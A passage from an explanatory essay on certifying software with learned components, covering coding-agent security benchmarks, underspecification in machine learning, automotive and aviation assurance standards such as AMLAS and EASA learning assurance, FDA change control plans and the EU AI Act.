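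One of these failures shows that a record of diligent work can prove little about security. Kimi-K3 had to write a component that imports archives. It read eleven files, compiled the whole program, wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug, and ended with 33 checks. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a standard routine that lets a file create arbitrary objects inside the program. An assessor who saw only the log would have judged the developer careful. Across the benchmark, models that took about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 produced secure solutions for fewer tasks.

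Wu and colleagues recommend having a second model review the first model's work, because 44% of the tasks were secured by at least one of the six models. But all six failed on 252 tasks, compared with about 107 expected from their individual success rates if their failures were independent. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than those rates suggest.

The benchmark is deliberately difficult, since the researchers favoured large, complicated repairs and every task comes from a place where human programmers had already made a mistake. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a far better result on 48 other tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 running in Claude Code produced code that was both functional and secure in 86.7% of attempts. Asking for security barely changed that figure, because more of the code was secure but less of it worked. Any percentage given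 for an agent's competence evidently needs to specify the kind of work it refers to.

The security of the code an agent writes also depends on the code already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identical tasks in two versions of a project, one with secure code elsewhere and one with vulnerable code. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the vulnerable version. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, on web applications, where insecure neighbouring programs lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4% compared with having no neighbours.

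When the researchers asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asked to explain it, they mostly said that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. A separate review step could therefore catch many of these mistakes, which supports the process view. But the researchers only asked for reviews of vulnerable code, so the figure does not show how often an agent would wrongly flag good code.

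### Testing the records themselves

Better data from industry would help most. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted intermediary that collects companies' fault records, removes the names and passes the records to researchers. For each project, the records would need to include the standard and level applied, the faults found before and after release, and which faults could have hurt somebody. Researchers would also need data on projects from companies with little experience, to separate the effect of a standard from the effect of culture.

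Daniels proposed an experiment that needs no confidential data. One team would verify existing open-source software to Level D, while another verified it to Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. This would measure what verification adds, but not the benefit of writing good requirements from the start. The researchers also wouldn't know how many defects both teams had missed unless they had planted some.

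Agents now make a larger version practical. Researchers could have the same model develop the braking car's software hundreds of times, randomly assigning each run to Level A, Level D or no standard, and then test each resulting program in a simulated car on dry and wet streets. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* takes a small step in this direction. With the same model and the same 48 tasks, its SecGent method raised the share of code that was both working and secure from 86.7% to 93.3%, so the procedure made a difference while the programmer's ability stayed the same.

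Such an experiment could also test process evidence directly. Experienced assessors would see only the records of each run and estimate how likely the car was to hit a pedestrian. If their estimates matched the simulated results, authorities would know how much weight to give good records. If the assessors did no better than chance, the records would be useless as evidence for that kind of software, even if the process had made the car safer. Repeating the trial with past projects by human teams would be slower and more expensive, but necessary before applying the results to human teams.

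## What is lost when a component is learned from data?

An assessor who reads the records of the car's brake controller can trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it, and from there to a test. For the pedestrian detector, the assessor can trace a requirement only as far as a file of several million numbers that nobody wrote. The developers designed the training that produced those numbers. They chose a network, collected street pictures, labelled the people in them, and ran a program that adjusted the numbers, and so the detector's behaviour, until the network's output mostly matched the labels.

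### Where the usual argument breaks

Suppose the detector must find people who carry umbrellas. Putzer and Wozniak point out that for a neural network, such requirements are only implicit in the training data, so engineers cannot attach them to a unit of software and trace them. A reviewer can count the pictures that contain umbrellas. But training on each picture changes numbers throughout the network, and the reviewer cannot identify which numbers are involved in detecting umbrellas or predict how the network will handle an unusually large umbrella in the dark.

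In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every case of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set lists only some cases and may contain few of the dangerous ones because they are rare. Training does not count as verification either, since a network that reproduces its training labels shows only that the training program worked.

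Developers can still specify parts of the task. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that anything 8 feet tall or more is not a pedestrian, and that anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is one. Falling snow should not change the classification. Such rules help engineers generate test pictures and reject absurd outputs while the car is driving, but they leave gaps. The second rule does not cover a person in a wheelchair, and it is hard to check by computer because a program would first have to recognise a leg, which is no easier to define than a pedestrian.

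Code coverage also loses most of its meaning. A network performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one photograph of an empty street can run nearly every line of its code. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many artificial neurons the tests activate. For *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), Henriksson, Borg and Englund interviewed two functional safety experts and concluded that branch coverage is irrelevant for a network. They would rather measure how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Some certification experts told Rushby that the real benefit of MC/DC is that it forces engineers to write detailed requirements. If so, that benefit is lost too, because nobody can write such requirements for the inside of a network.

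ISO 26262 requires engineers to assess every failed software test, and a programmer can normally correct each failure once it is known. A neural network nearly always gets some of its test pictures wrong, so its developers have to accept an error rate, as they do for hardware. But the network's errors are systematic faults, so the same picture produces the same mistake in every car that uses that detector.

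### How much of ISO 26262 survives

The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units of software. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) judged that about 40% of the 34, or roughly 14, do not apply at all to a learned unit, such as the rule against using a variable name twice. The other 20 or so apply, some unchanged and some only after adaptation. Boundary-value tests still apply because testers can run them without looking inside the unit. Fault injection also applies, since testers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. A walkthrough needs adapting because people cannot read a network the way they read code.

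At level D, the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 methods. According to Henriksson and colleagues, seven of these need adapting: semi-formal notations, inspection, semi-formal verification, static code analysis, back-to-back tests, branch coverage and MC/DC. The two experts mainly advised moving the requirements from the finished network to its architecture and training.

Putzer and Wozniak cite the same analysis as evidence that most of the methods could be used for machine learning, and give the initialisation of variables as an example. That reading is generous, because initialising variables properly prevents bugs in the program that runs the network but hardly affects whether the network recognises a person.

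A simple count treats all methods as equally important. In their later report, Salay and Czarnecki looked only at verification and testing. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged over the four integrity levels. The table shows the weighted share that remains usable.

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
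| A specification, but nobody can read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply to it, unless a partial specification makes more of them usable. Many of the remaining methods test the detector from the outside, and such tests cannot support claims about very rare failures.

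### Equal scores, different behaviour

The usual defence of process evidence is that a careful procedure tends to give a good product. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested a similar claim for machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 5 and 5 satisfy it as well as 9 and 1 do.

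The researchers retrained production-grade models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. They changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. In every application they studied, the models had practically the same held-out scores but differed in stress tests of behaviour important in real use.

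With underspecification, one training run may learn a mistake and the next may not. Misleading data is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it on the same pictures would probably reproduce the mistake, because the ink helps to predict the labels.

The car's developers could train the detector ten times and get versions that each find 99% of the people in ordinary test pictures. In a stress test with people carrying umbrellas at night, one version might find 95% of them and another 60%. The ten development files would differ only in the seed and the stress test results, so a file without stress tests would be equally good evidence for the best version and the worst. A reader could learn something from it about the range of detectors the procedure can produce, but very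 little about where in that range the installed one lies.

Human programmers vary as well, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. With machine learning, a company can repeat the training and measure the variation, which it can rarely afford to do with teams of people. If all ten detectors do well in the stress tests, the record of the procedure becomes much better evidence.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. For the car, testers could score wheelchair users separately from other pedestrians, add rain to a whole set of pictures, or compare pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the person holds an umbrella. Each test covers only conditions that somebody thought of, so ten detectors that agree about umbrellas may still disagree about people on crutches if nobody thought to test for them.

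Later work suggests that ordinary scores are more informative than this history might imply. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image models and found that those with higher scores on familiar data usually also did better on data from a new source. The relationship was weaker for some kinds of data, including tissue images from different hospitals. This finding is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, who studied how models with the same ordinary score differ, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores varied widely. A developer can therefore use ordinary scores to discard bad detectors, but needs stress tests to choose among those with similarly high scores.

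### Why the detector's score is not the car's safety

Even a trustworthy score describes the detector and not the car. Engineers therefore need to know which score the car requires. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked this out for a system that warns pilots before they taxi past a No Entry sign. The safety analysis allowed the learned part to overlook a sign at most once in 5,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 pictures during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It overlooks the sign if the network misses it 7 times or more. If the chance of a miss is *p* for each picture and the misses are independent, the probability of this is

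Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pictures out of 12. With *p* = 10%, the result is about one in 20,000, well within the target. The target still holds at about 12.4%. So a network that misses a tenth of all pictures, which sounds poor, would be good enough.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but Pai admits that for successive pictures of one sign they are not. If a branch hides half of the sign, the network may miss it 12 times in a row. In the worst case, the network finds a sign in all of its pictures or in none, so a 10% miss rate means that the system overlooks a tenth of all signs, 500 times as many as the target allows. Pai replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the system with realistic sequences. This is reasonable as long as they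 count overlooked signs and not only missed pictures. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the system meets the target takes about 15,000 approaches without an overlooked sign.

The same arithmetic applies to the braking car, whose assurance case allows one failure in 100,000 encounters. Suppose the software brakes if the detector finds a person in at least 3 of 5 successive pictures, and the detector misses the person in 1% of pictures, with each miss independent of the others. The car then fails to brake when the detector misses three or more of the five, which happens about once in 101,500 encounters, so it just meets its target.

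A second detector might also find people in 99% of pictures, doing slightly better than the first with most people but never finding the one pedestrian in 1,000 who carries a certain kind of umbrella. A car with this detector would fail about once in 1,000 encounters, a hundred times too often, even though both detectors have the same overall score.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. At 20 pictures a second, 300 hours of driving a year produce 21.6 million pictures. If a person is wrongly detected in one picture in 1,000, a car that braked at every detection would brake for nothing about 21,600 times a year. With the 3-in-5 rule and independent errors, it would do so roughly once in eight years. Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms, so it is too optimistic, as Pai says.

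The rule also delays braking, because five pictures take up to a fifth of a second longer than one. At 44 km/h, the car covers another 2.4 metres in that time. The developers could improve the detector's effective score by voting over more pictures, but the car would then brake even later and might hit the pedestrian.

### A process made for learned parts

One response is to give machine learning its own disciplined process. Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan (2021), in *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks*, treat AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software. The German lifecycle prescribes a blueprint for learned parts, which is a template process for one type of AI. Blueprints are specific to a type because a network trained on labelled pictures needs different steps from a program that plans with symbols. The team starts with the detector's requirements and the level of performance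 needed to meet them, and delivers the detector with a confidence value, λ_AI, which Putzer and Wozniak compare to the failure rate λ of a hardware part.

Engineers could use a value of this kind in the same calculations as the failure rate of a brake sensor, but Putzer and Wozniak left the method for calculating it to later papers. The comparison with hardware is also doubtful, because a detector does not wear out and its failures depend on what is in the street. Because of underspecification, two runs of the same blueprint could produce detectors that need different values. The team would then have to test each finished detector under stress, and λ_AI would depend more on those tests than on the process.

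More recent work from fortiss, where Wozniak and Putzer developed the idea, lets the confidence vary with the conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies a car that parks itself. It traces the car's hazards to measurable conditions such as rain, fog and light, and combines these with uncertainty about the data and the model in a Bayesian network. While the car drives, the network recalculates how far to trust the object detector. This could give the braking car the warning missing from the umbrella scenario, that the detection range is probably shorter than usual.

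The limits of the acceptable conditions need checking too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. As printed, the rules contradict each other in some lighting conditions: one puts every speed above 44 km/h outside the limits, and another allows 60 km/h if the rain is not too heavy.

### An argument in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021 by safety researchers at the University of York, asks for an argument at every stage and not only for a completed process. Each of its six stages produces evidence for one part of the assurance case. Applied to the car's detector, they are:

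1. Assurance scoping. The team takes the safety requirements that the car's hazard analysis has assigned to the detector, and describes the streets where it will work and the parts around it.
2. Safety requirements. Engineers turn "find people in time" into things they can measure on a model, such as a maximum miss rate at 25 metres and the rain and darkness in which it must hold.
3. Data management. The team states what would make the pictures relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects them and checks them against that statement.
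4. Model learning. Developers choose a type of model, train it, test it internally and justify their choices.
5. Model verification. Testers check the model against the safety requirements with pictures that played no part in its development.
6. Model deployment. Engineers install the detector, test it in the car and monitor whether the assumptions from the earlier stages still hold.

The stress tests in Underspecification clearly fit stage 5, where a team could run them on the exact model that the factory will install. Pai's calculation would help in stage 2, where a team must derive a miss rate but is given no method. Pai makes a similar criticism of Gauerhof and colleagues, who worked with several of the York researchers on a pedestrian detector in 2020. They justified their choice of measurements but gave little guidance on how to derive the numbers from the safety goals.

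A more serious weakness is that one omission can pass through several stages unnoticed. If nobody lists umbrellas as a condition in stage 2, the team will not ask for pictures of them in stage 3, and the testers may have none in stage 5. Each stage is then consistent with the one before it, so the case looks complete. Monitoring in stage 6 could still reveal the gap, but only after the car has encountered somebody with an umbrella.

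### Simpler parts around the learned one

Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand every critical component almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers do understand. They contrast this dependability perspective with a trustworthiness perspective, where the aim is to gain confidence in the learned part itself, as in the AI Blueprint and AMLAS. Real systems can combine the two.

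Understanding a system matters partly because it reduces the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if assessors are 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, *n* hours of operation without a failure make another 10*n* such hours likely. Without that prior confidence, the same test gives only even odds of another *n* hours without a failure. If the first cars on the road will drive 100,000 hours in their first year, then with the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to begin, and each safe year supports a larger fleet in the next. This reasoning may not apply to learned components, because nobody understands them well enough to justify the 95% confidence, but it might apply to a simple guard.

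Salay and Czarnecki suggest a possible guard for the car. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be fully specified, but engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and could implement it with radar or laser sensors and conventional software. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the guard doesn't need a definition of what a person looks like, and an umbrella or a wheelchair makes no difference.

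But a guard with a range of 10 metres protects people only if the car can stop within 10 metres. With the same half-second delay, the car can do that only at speeds up to about 26 km/h on a wet road and 33 km/h on a dry one. If it keeps its wet-road limit of 44 km/h, it still hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. The manufacturer can therefore base its safety argument on the guard and accept a slow car, or let the car drive faster and depend on the learned detector again. The guard may also stop the car for an empty cardboard box.

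Bloomfield and Rushby concede a larger problem, which is that in many systems the guard also needs machine learning, because it has to perceive other road users. In the parking car, for example, the emergency brake is supposed to catch mistakes in the planned path, but it acts only when the learned object detector detects an obstacle. If the detector misses a child, the brake does not engage.

Their answer is defence in depth. A learned guard can have a simpler guard, and so on until engineers reach one they fully understand. Different kinds of models can also check each other. Salay and colleagues propose using two pedestrian recognisers with different designs and training sets, and treating any disagreement as a warning. This helps less if neither training set includes pedestrians with umbrellas. Defence in depth works best where the last guard can enforce something simple, such as a low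 speed, that keeps people safe whatever the learned parts get wrong.

### What foundation models change

The repairs from 2020 and 2021 depend on the manufacturer training its own detector. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on very broad data for others to use in many tasks. A car maker that buys one usually cannot inspect the training pictures, repeat the training with ten different seeds or state in advance what the data must contain. It can still test the model in the car and put guards around it, so buying the model affects the dependability perspective least.

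Some of these models turn camera images and instructions directly into actions. In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised against using a single network to steer a car directly from its sensor data. The internal structure of such a network emerges during training and can change arbitrarily with retraining, so an assessor has no stable parts to examine.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a foundation model to translate camera pictures into an explicit description of the scene, rather than to control the vehicle directly. The description lists objects, positions and relations, which conventional software can check. The model should also report how uncertain its answer is, under which conditions the answer holds, and when it cannot give a reliable answer. A monitor switches from the learned controller to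 a simpler, verified one if the car approaches a safety limit. Foundation models may also help engineers draft specifications and test scenarios, but other tools must check the results.

An interface like this would correct a fault in the braking car, whose detector gives the same output for an empty street as for one it cannot see properly. It does not guarantee that the model will report low confidence when its view is poor. If the description of the scene leaves out a pedestrian and reports high confidence, the monitor and the verified controller will both work correctly but treat the street as empty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the description. They offer a research agenda, and the value of its safeguards will depend on how often a model's reported uncertainty rises before it misses somebody.

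## What certifiers ask of systems with learned components

Manufacturers are already applying for approval of systems with learned components, so regulators have to make decisions before researchers agree on how to assure these components. Most regulators still require evidence about the development process, but they have extended this requirement to training data and added direct tests of the finished model. They differ mainly in how much evidence they require before the public uses a system and how much they are willing to gather afterwards.

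### Aviation: learning assurance step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed scheme, which it calls learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process, and that the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will also perform adequately on data outside those samples. Assessors can at least trace a requirement to a data set and a test when there is no line of code to trace it to.

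EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, in which the team trains and tests the model before starting to install it. An imaginary camera that warns the pilot of a small aircraft about other traffic shows how this works.

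1. Requirements. Suppose a pilot needs 15 seconds to find the other aircraft and turn away. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 60 metres per second close at 120, so the camera must detect traffic at 1,800 metres.
2. Data management. The team collects and labels pictures for training, validation and testing. At 1,800 metres, an 11-metre wingspan is only about 23 pixels wide in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees, so the data must contain many very small aircraft.
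3. Learning process management. Before training, developers choose the candidate networks, the measures of success and the rule for selecting a model.
4. Model training. They train different versions and compare them on the validation pictures.
5. Learning process verification. They evaluate the selected model on the test pictures, estimate how well it will handle new ones, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
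6. Model implementation. Engineers adapt the model to the aircraft's computer. If they halve the resolution to save time, the distant aircraft shrinks to about 12 pixels.
7. Inference model verification and integration. They check the speed, memory use and accuracy of the installed model, because the previous step may have made it worse.
8. Independent data and learning verification. A further check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
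9. Requirements verification. Engineers test the complete system against the requirements from the first step.

The test pictures in step 5 provide weaker evidence if developers also use them to choose between models. Suppose ten models each find 95% of aircraft and make unrelated mistakes. On 1,000 test pictures, the best of the ten will typically score about 96% by luck. Cima and colleagues therefore want strict control over any repeated use of the test set. An assessor can verify that control only from records, so the strength of the product evidence (the test score) depends on process evidence (the records).

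Even a sound test result applies only to images like those in the test. Cima and colleagues call it essential to check in flight that the camera's input still resembles the data the team planned for. Without that check, a condition the team forgot, such as gliders, could go unnoticed through all nine steps, as umbrellas could under AMLAS.

### What EASA has published, and what is binding

EASA's March 2024 concept paper turns these steps into objectives for applicants. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance, though the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper covers two levels of AI, one that assists people and one that cooperates with them under their oversight.

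The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics at these two levels. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. EASA also plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to particular fields, and it lists rules on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes among the candidates for amendment. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft third version of the concept paper for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and a third level, "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. So by September 2026 an applicant could see fairly clearly what EASA would ask for, but the specific requirements for AI were not yet binding.

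EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. The agency asks which data the developer selected, how the model performs in abnormal conditions, how somebody will notice if performance declines, and whether the human role is realistic, because "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also asks what expertise and audit access the authority itself needs, which standards on developers' competence usually omit.

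The same paper has a rule for AI tools used in safety-related work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, they must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This would let a company use a coding agent without proving anything about the agent, as long as the verification is independent. A check by a second agent that makes the same mistakes would hardly count as independent verification.

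The W-shaped process fits poorly when the applicant did not train the model. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software that lets commercial language models fly drones. Its developers ran 937 unit tests, 116 integration tests and 29 adversarial cases, and flew small aircraft in netted cages. They point out that EASA's process assumes the applicant controls training, which they do not. They also admit that their project lacks much of what certification would add, including a formal safety assessment, independent verification, and validation outside a cage. EASA would have to either require more evidence about the whole system and less about training, or keep such models out of safety-related functions.

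Another concern is that companies are helping to write rules they will have to follow. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the training company CAE sat on the group that helped draft the proposal, as did the US aviation regulator, the FAA. These companies know the technology, but they also have an interest in the outcome, so the public consultation matters.

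### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

EASA and the FAA rely on industry standards for technical detail. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, gives objectives for developing the learned part of an aircraft or air traffic system.

The seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models trained on labelled data that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function whose failure could be worse than "major", which corresponds to level C in DO-178C. The committee says it set these limits because the technology is new. A camera that detects other aircraft might qualify if it only helps an alert pilot. If the same camera steered an aircraft with nobody on board, failing to detect another aircraft could cause a collision, and the draft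 would not apply. Whether the draft applies therefore depends on the camera's role in the whole system, as one would expect from the location claim.

The draft requires a hazard assessment of the aircraft function and derives requirements for the model's performance and data from the system. But the presentation also calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is wrong on its own, because two detectors with equal scores can make a car fail at very different rates. Zheng and colleagues criticize current practice in general on similar grounds. They argue that tests of accuracy, variety of inputs or the activity of artificial neurons are weak evidence of the system's safety, and that even a proof about a model helps only if somebody connects it to the system's requirements. The draft's hazard assessment could provide that connection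 if assessors insist on it.

The standard's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Its target publication date has moved from the end of 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft. The first edition leaves out security and human factors. Separate reports on both are due at the same time as the standard, and one on reinforcement learning is planned for mid-2027. Until the security and human factors reports are finished, developers may find little guidance in the standard on forged inputs or on pilots who trust the camera too much.

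### The FAA, and what has been approved

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes starting with simple, low-risk uses and building on experience. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but currently different. EASA is writing a general framework first, while the FAA prefers to develop its methods through individual projects.

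Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Collins Aerospace brought the FAA a small learned component that calculates the best cruising altitude. The company chose it to test the route to certification, not to offer a new capability, and worked with the agency for more than a year. Kyle Ford of Collins said the work proved it could be done, though Evans does not report a formal approval. Starting with a harmless component is sensible, but assessing one that saves fuel teaches the FAA little about how to assess one that must detect other aircraft.

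Ford also stressed that the model is frozen before installation and always gives the same output for the same input. EUROCAE's working group calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic". Both can be right, since a model whose training involved chance can still be deterministic once finished. Freezing the model makes the test results apply to the product in service, but it doesn't make the product's behaviour on new inputs predictable.

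The best-documented certification application for a safety function is for PilotEye, a traffic camera that Daedalean developed with the American manufacturer Avidyne. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, and EASA is reviewing the system in parallel. AIN (2025) reported in June that the companies were seeking level C, had completed two of four audits and expected certification by the end of the year. In October, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Five years after the application, no approval appears to have been announced.

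The FAA has adopted AI for its own work. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) cites an airspace management system that the agency introduced in September 2026, under which controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells automation, argue that guidance in aviation, space and nuclear power now requires the same pattern: an authoritative, validated reference, an independent check on every important action, explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs, a human who can override, and a documented lifecycle. "Requires" is too strong, because they acknowledge that their sources include roadmaps, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard. The agreement is still notable because most of these safeguards lie outside the learned component.

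### Roads: three standards and a permit

Aviation authorities have delayed approving learned safety functions, but driverless cars already carry passengers. Three voluntary standards each cover a different part of showing that these cars are safe.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that involve no malfunction. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For example, a pedestrian with an umbrella on a dark, wet street is an unknown hazard until a test reveals the problem. Engineers can then reduce the car's speed in those conditions. The team must also keep searching for unknown hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

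ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned components themselves. It extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the detector's safety requirements, its data sets and the argument that it is good enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can later replace with a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it remotely. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but leaves the methods and the acceptable level of risk to the company. The company must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the case. For the braking car, one indicator could be how often the detector first finds a pedestrian at less than 25 metres,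 which could reveal problems caused by a dirty lens or an unusual umbrella before anybody is hurt.

Meeting any of the three standards does not give a company legal permission to operate self-driving cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify that a car meets federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves its driving software before sale. California requires permits from one state agency for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, while another agency regulates passenger services. The company must state where and in what conditions its cars will drive. After launch, it must report crashes to the federal regulator, which can demand a recall.

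The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require approval before the vehicles enter service. Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety documentation, and tests on tracks and roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report on their safety.

The American arrangement depends heavily on honest reporting. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually safe after a collision, but this time the pedestrian was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state could act quickly once it had the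 facts, but only after the pedestrian had been injured.

### Medicine: approving changes in advance

Every software update weakens the evidence from earlier versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers can submit with a device under a 2022 law. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without a new submission. The agency wants useful improvements to reach patients sooner while it keeps control over what may change.

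In its final guidance, from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for carrying them out, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect each other. The protocol covers data, retraining, tests and the release of updates. Suppose a program marks possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each new version only if it finds at least 90% of strokes in every listed age group and raises no more false alarms than the previous version. The company needs a new submission if it wants the program to look for tumours as well.

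The FDA approves a procedure that allows an update only if the new model passes a test, so the process evidence includes a product test. This helps guard against underspecification, but only for weaknesses that somebody thought to test for. If the company uses the same test scans for twenty updates, it may gradually select models that happen to do well on those scans, so it needs new scans.

Utah is collecting evidence through supervised use. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved trial in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly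 sample.

Even a perfect record would prove little. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 patients without a serious error support a claim of at most about 3 errors in 100, and 500 patients support a claim of at most about 6 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose risks are limited, but not for drugs that can kill. Much of the patients' safety therefore comes from the short list of drugs, whatever the AI gets wrong.

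The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every mistake. They may become less attentive after approving fifty good prescriptions in a row, so the organisers could add a few deliberately wrong ones to measure how many the physicians catch. The weekly sample would also reveal mistakes slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, they would find a mistake about once every five weeks. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, and evidence from acne treatment would be of little use in judging those renewals, because the patients and possible harms are different.

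### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements across sectors for AI it classes as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, use sufficiently representative data, and ensure that the system records events automatically and is suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also keep technical documentation of the system's design, data, tests and human oversight, and have a quality management system that covers all of development. After release, the provider must monitor the product and report serious incidents.

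The Act's competence requirements apply to users as well as developers. Providers and deployers must make sure their staff understand AI well enough for their work. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Covering users makes sense when a system's safety depends on somebody noticing a mistake.

As adopted, the Act applies these requirements directly to many medical devices but only indirectly to aircraft and cars, whose regulators must take them into account when they write new rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's technical requirements. The aim is to avoid two competing certification systems. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how the agency has matched some of its ethics objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, to articles of the Act and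 moved others, such as preventing over-reliance on AI, into its human factors guidance.

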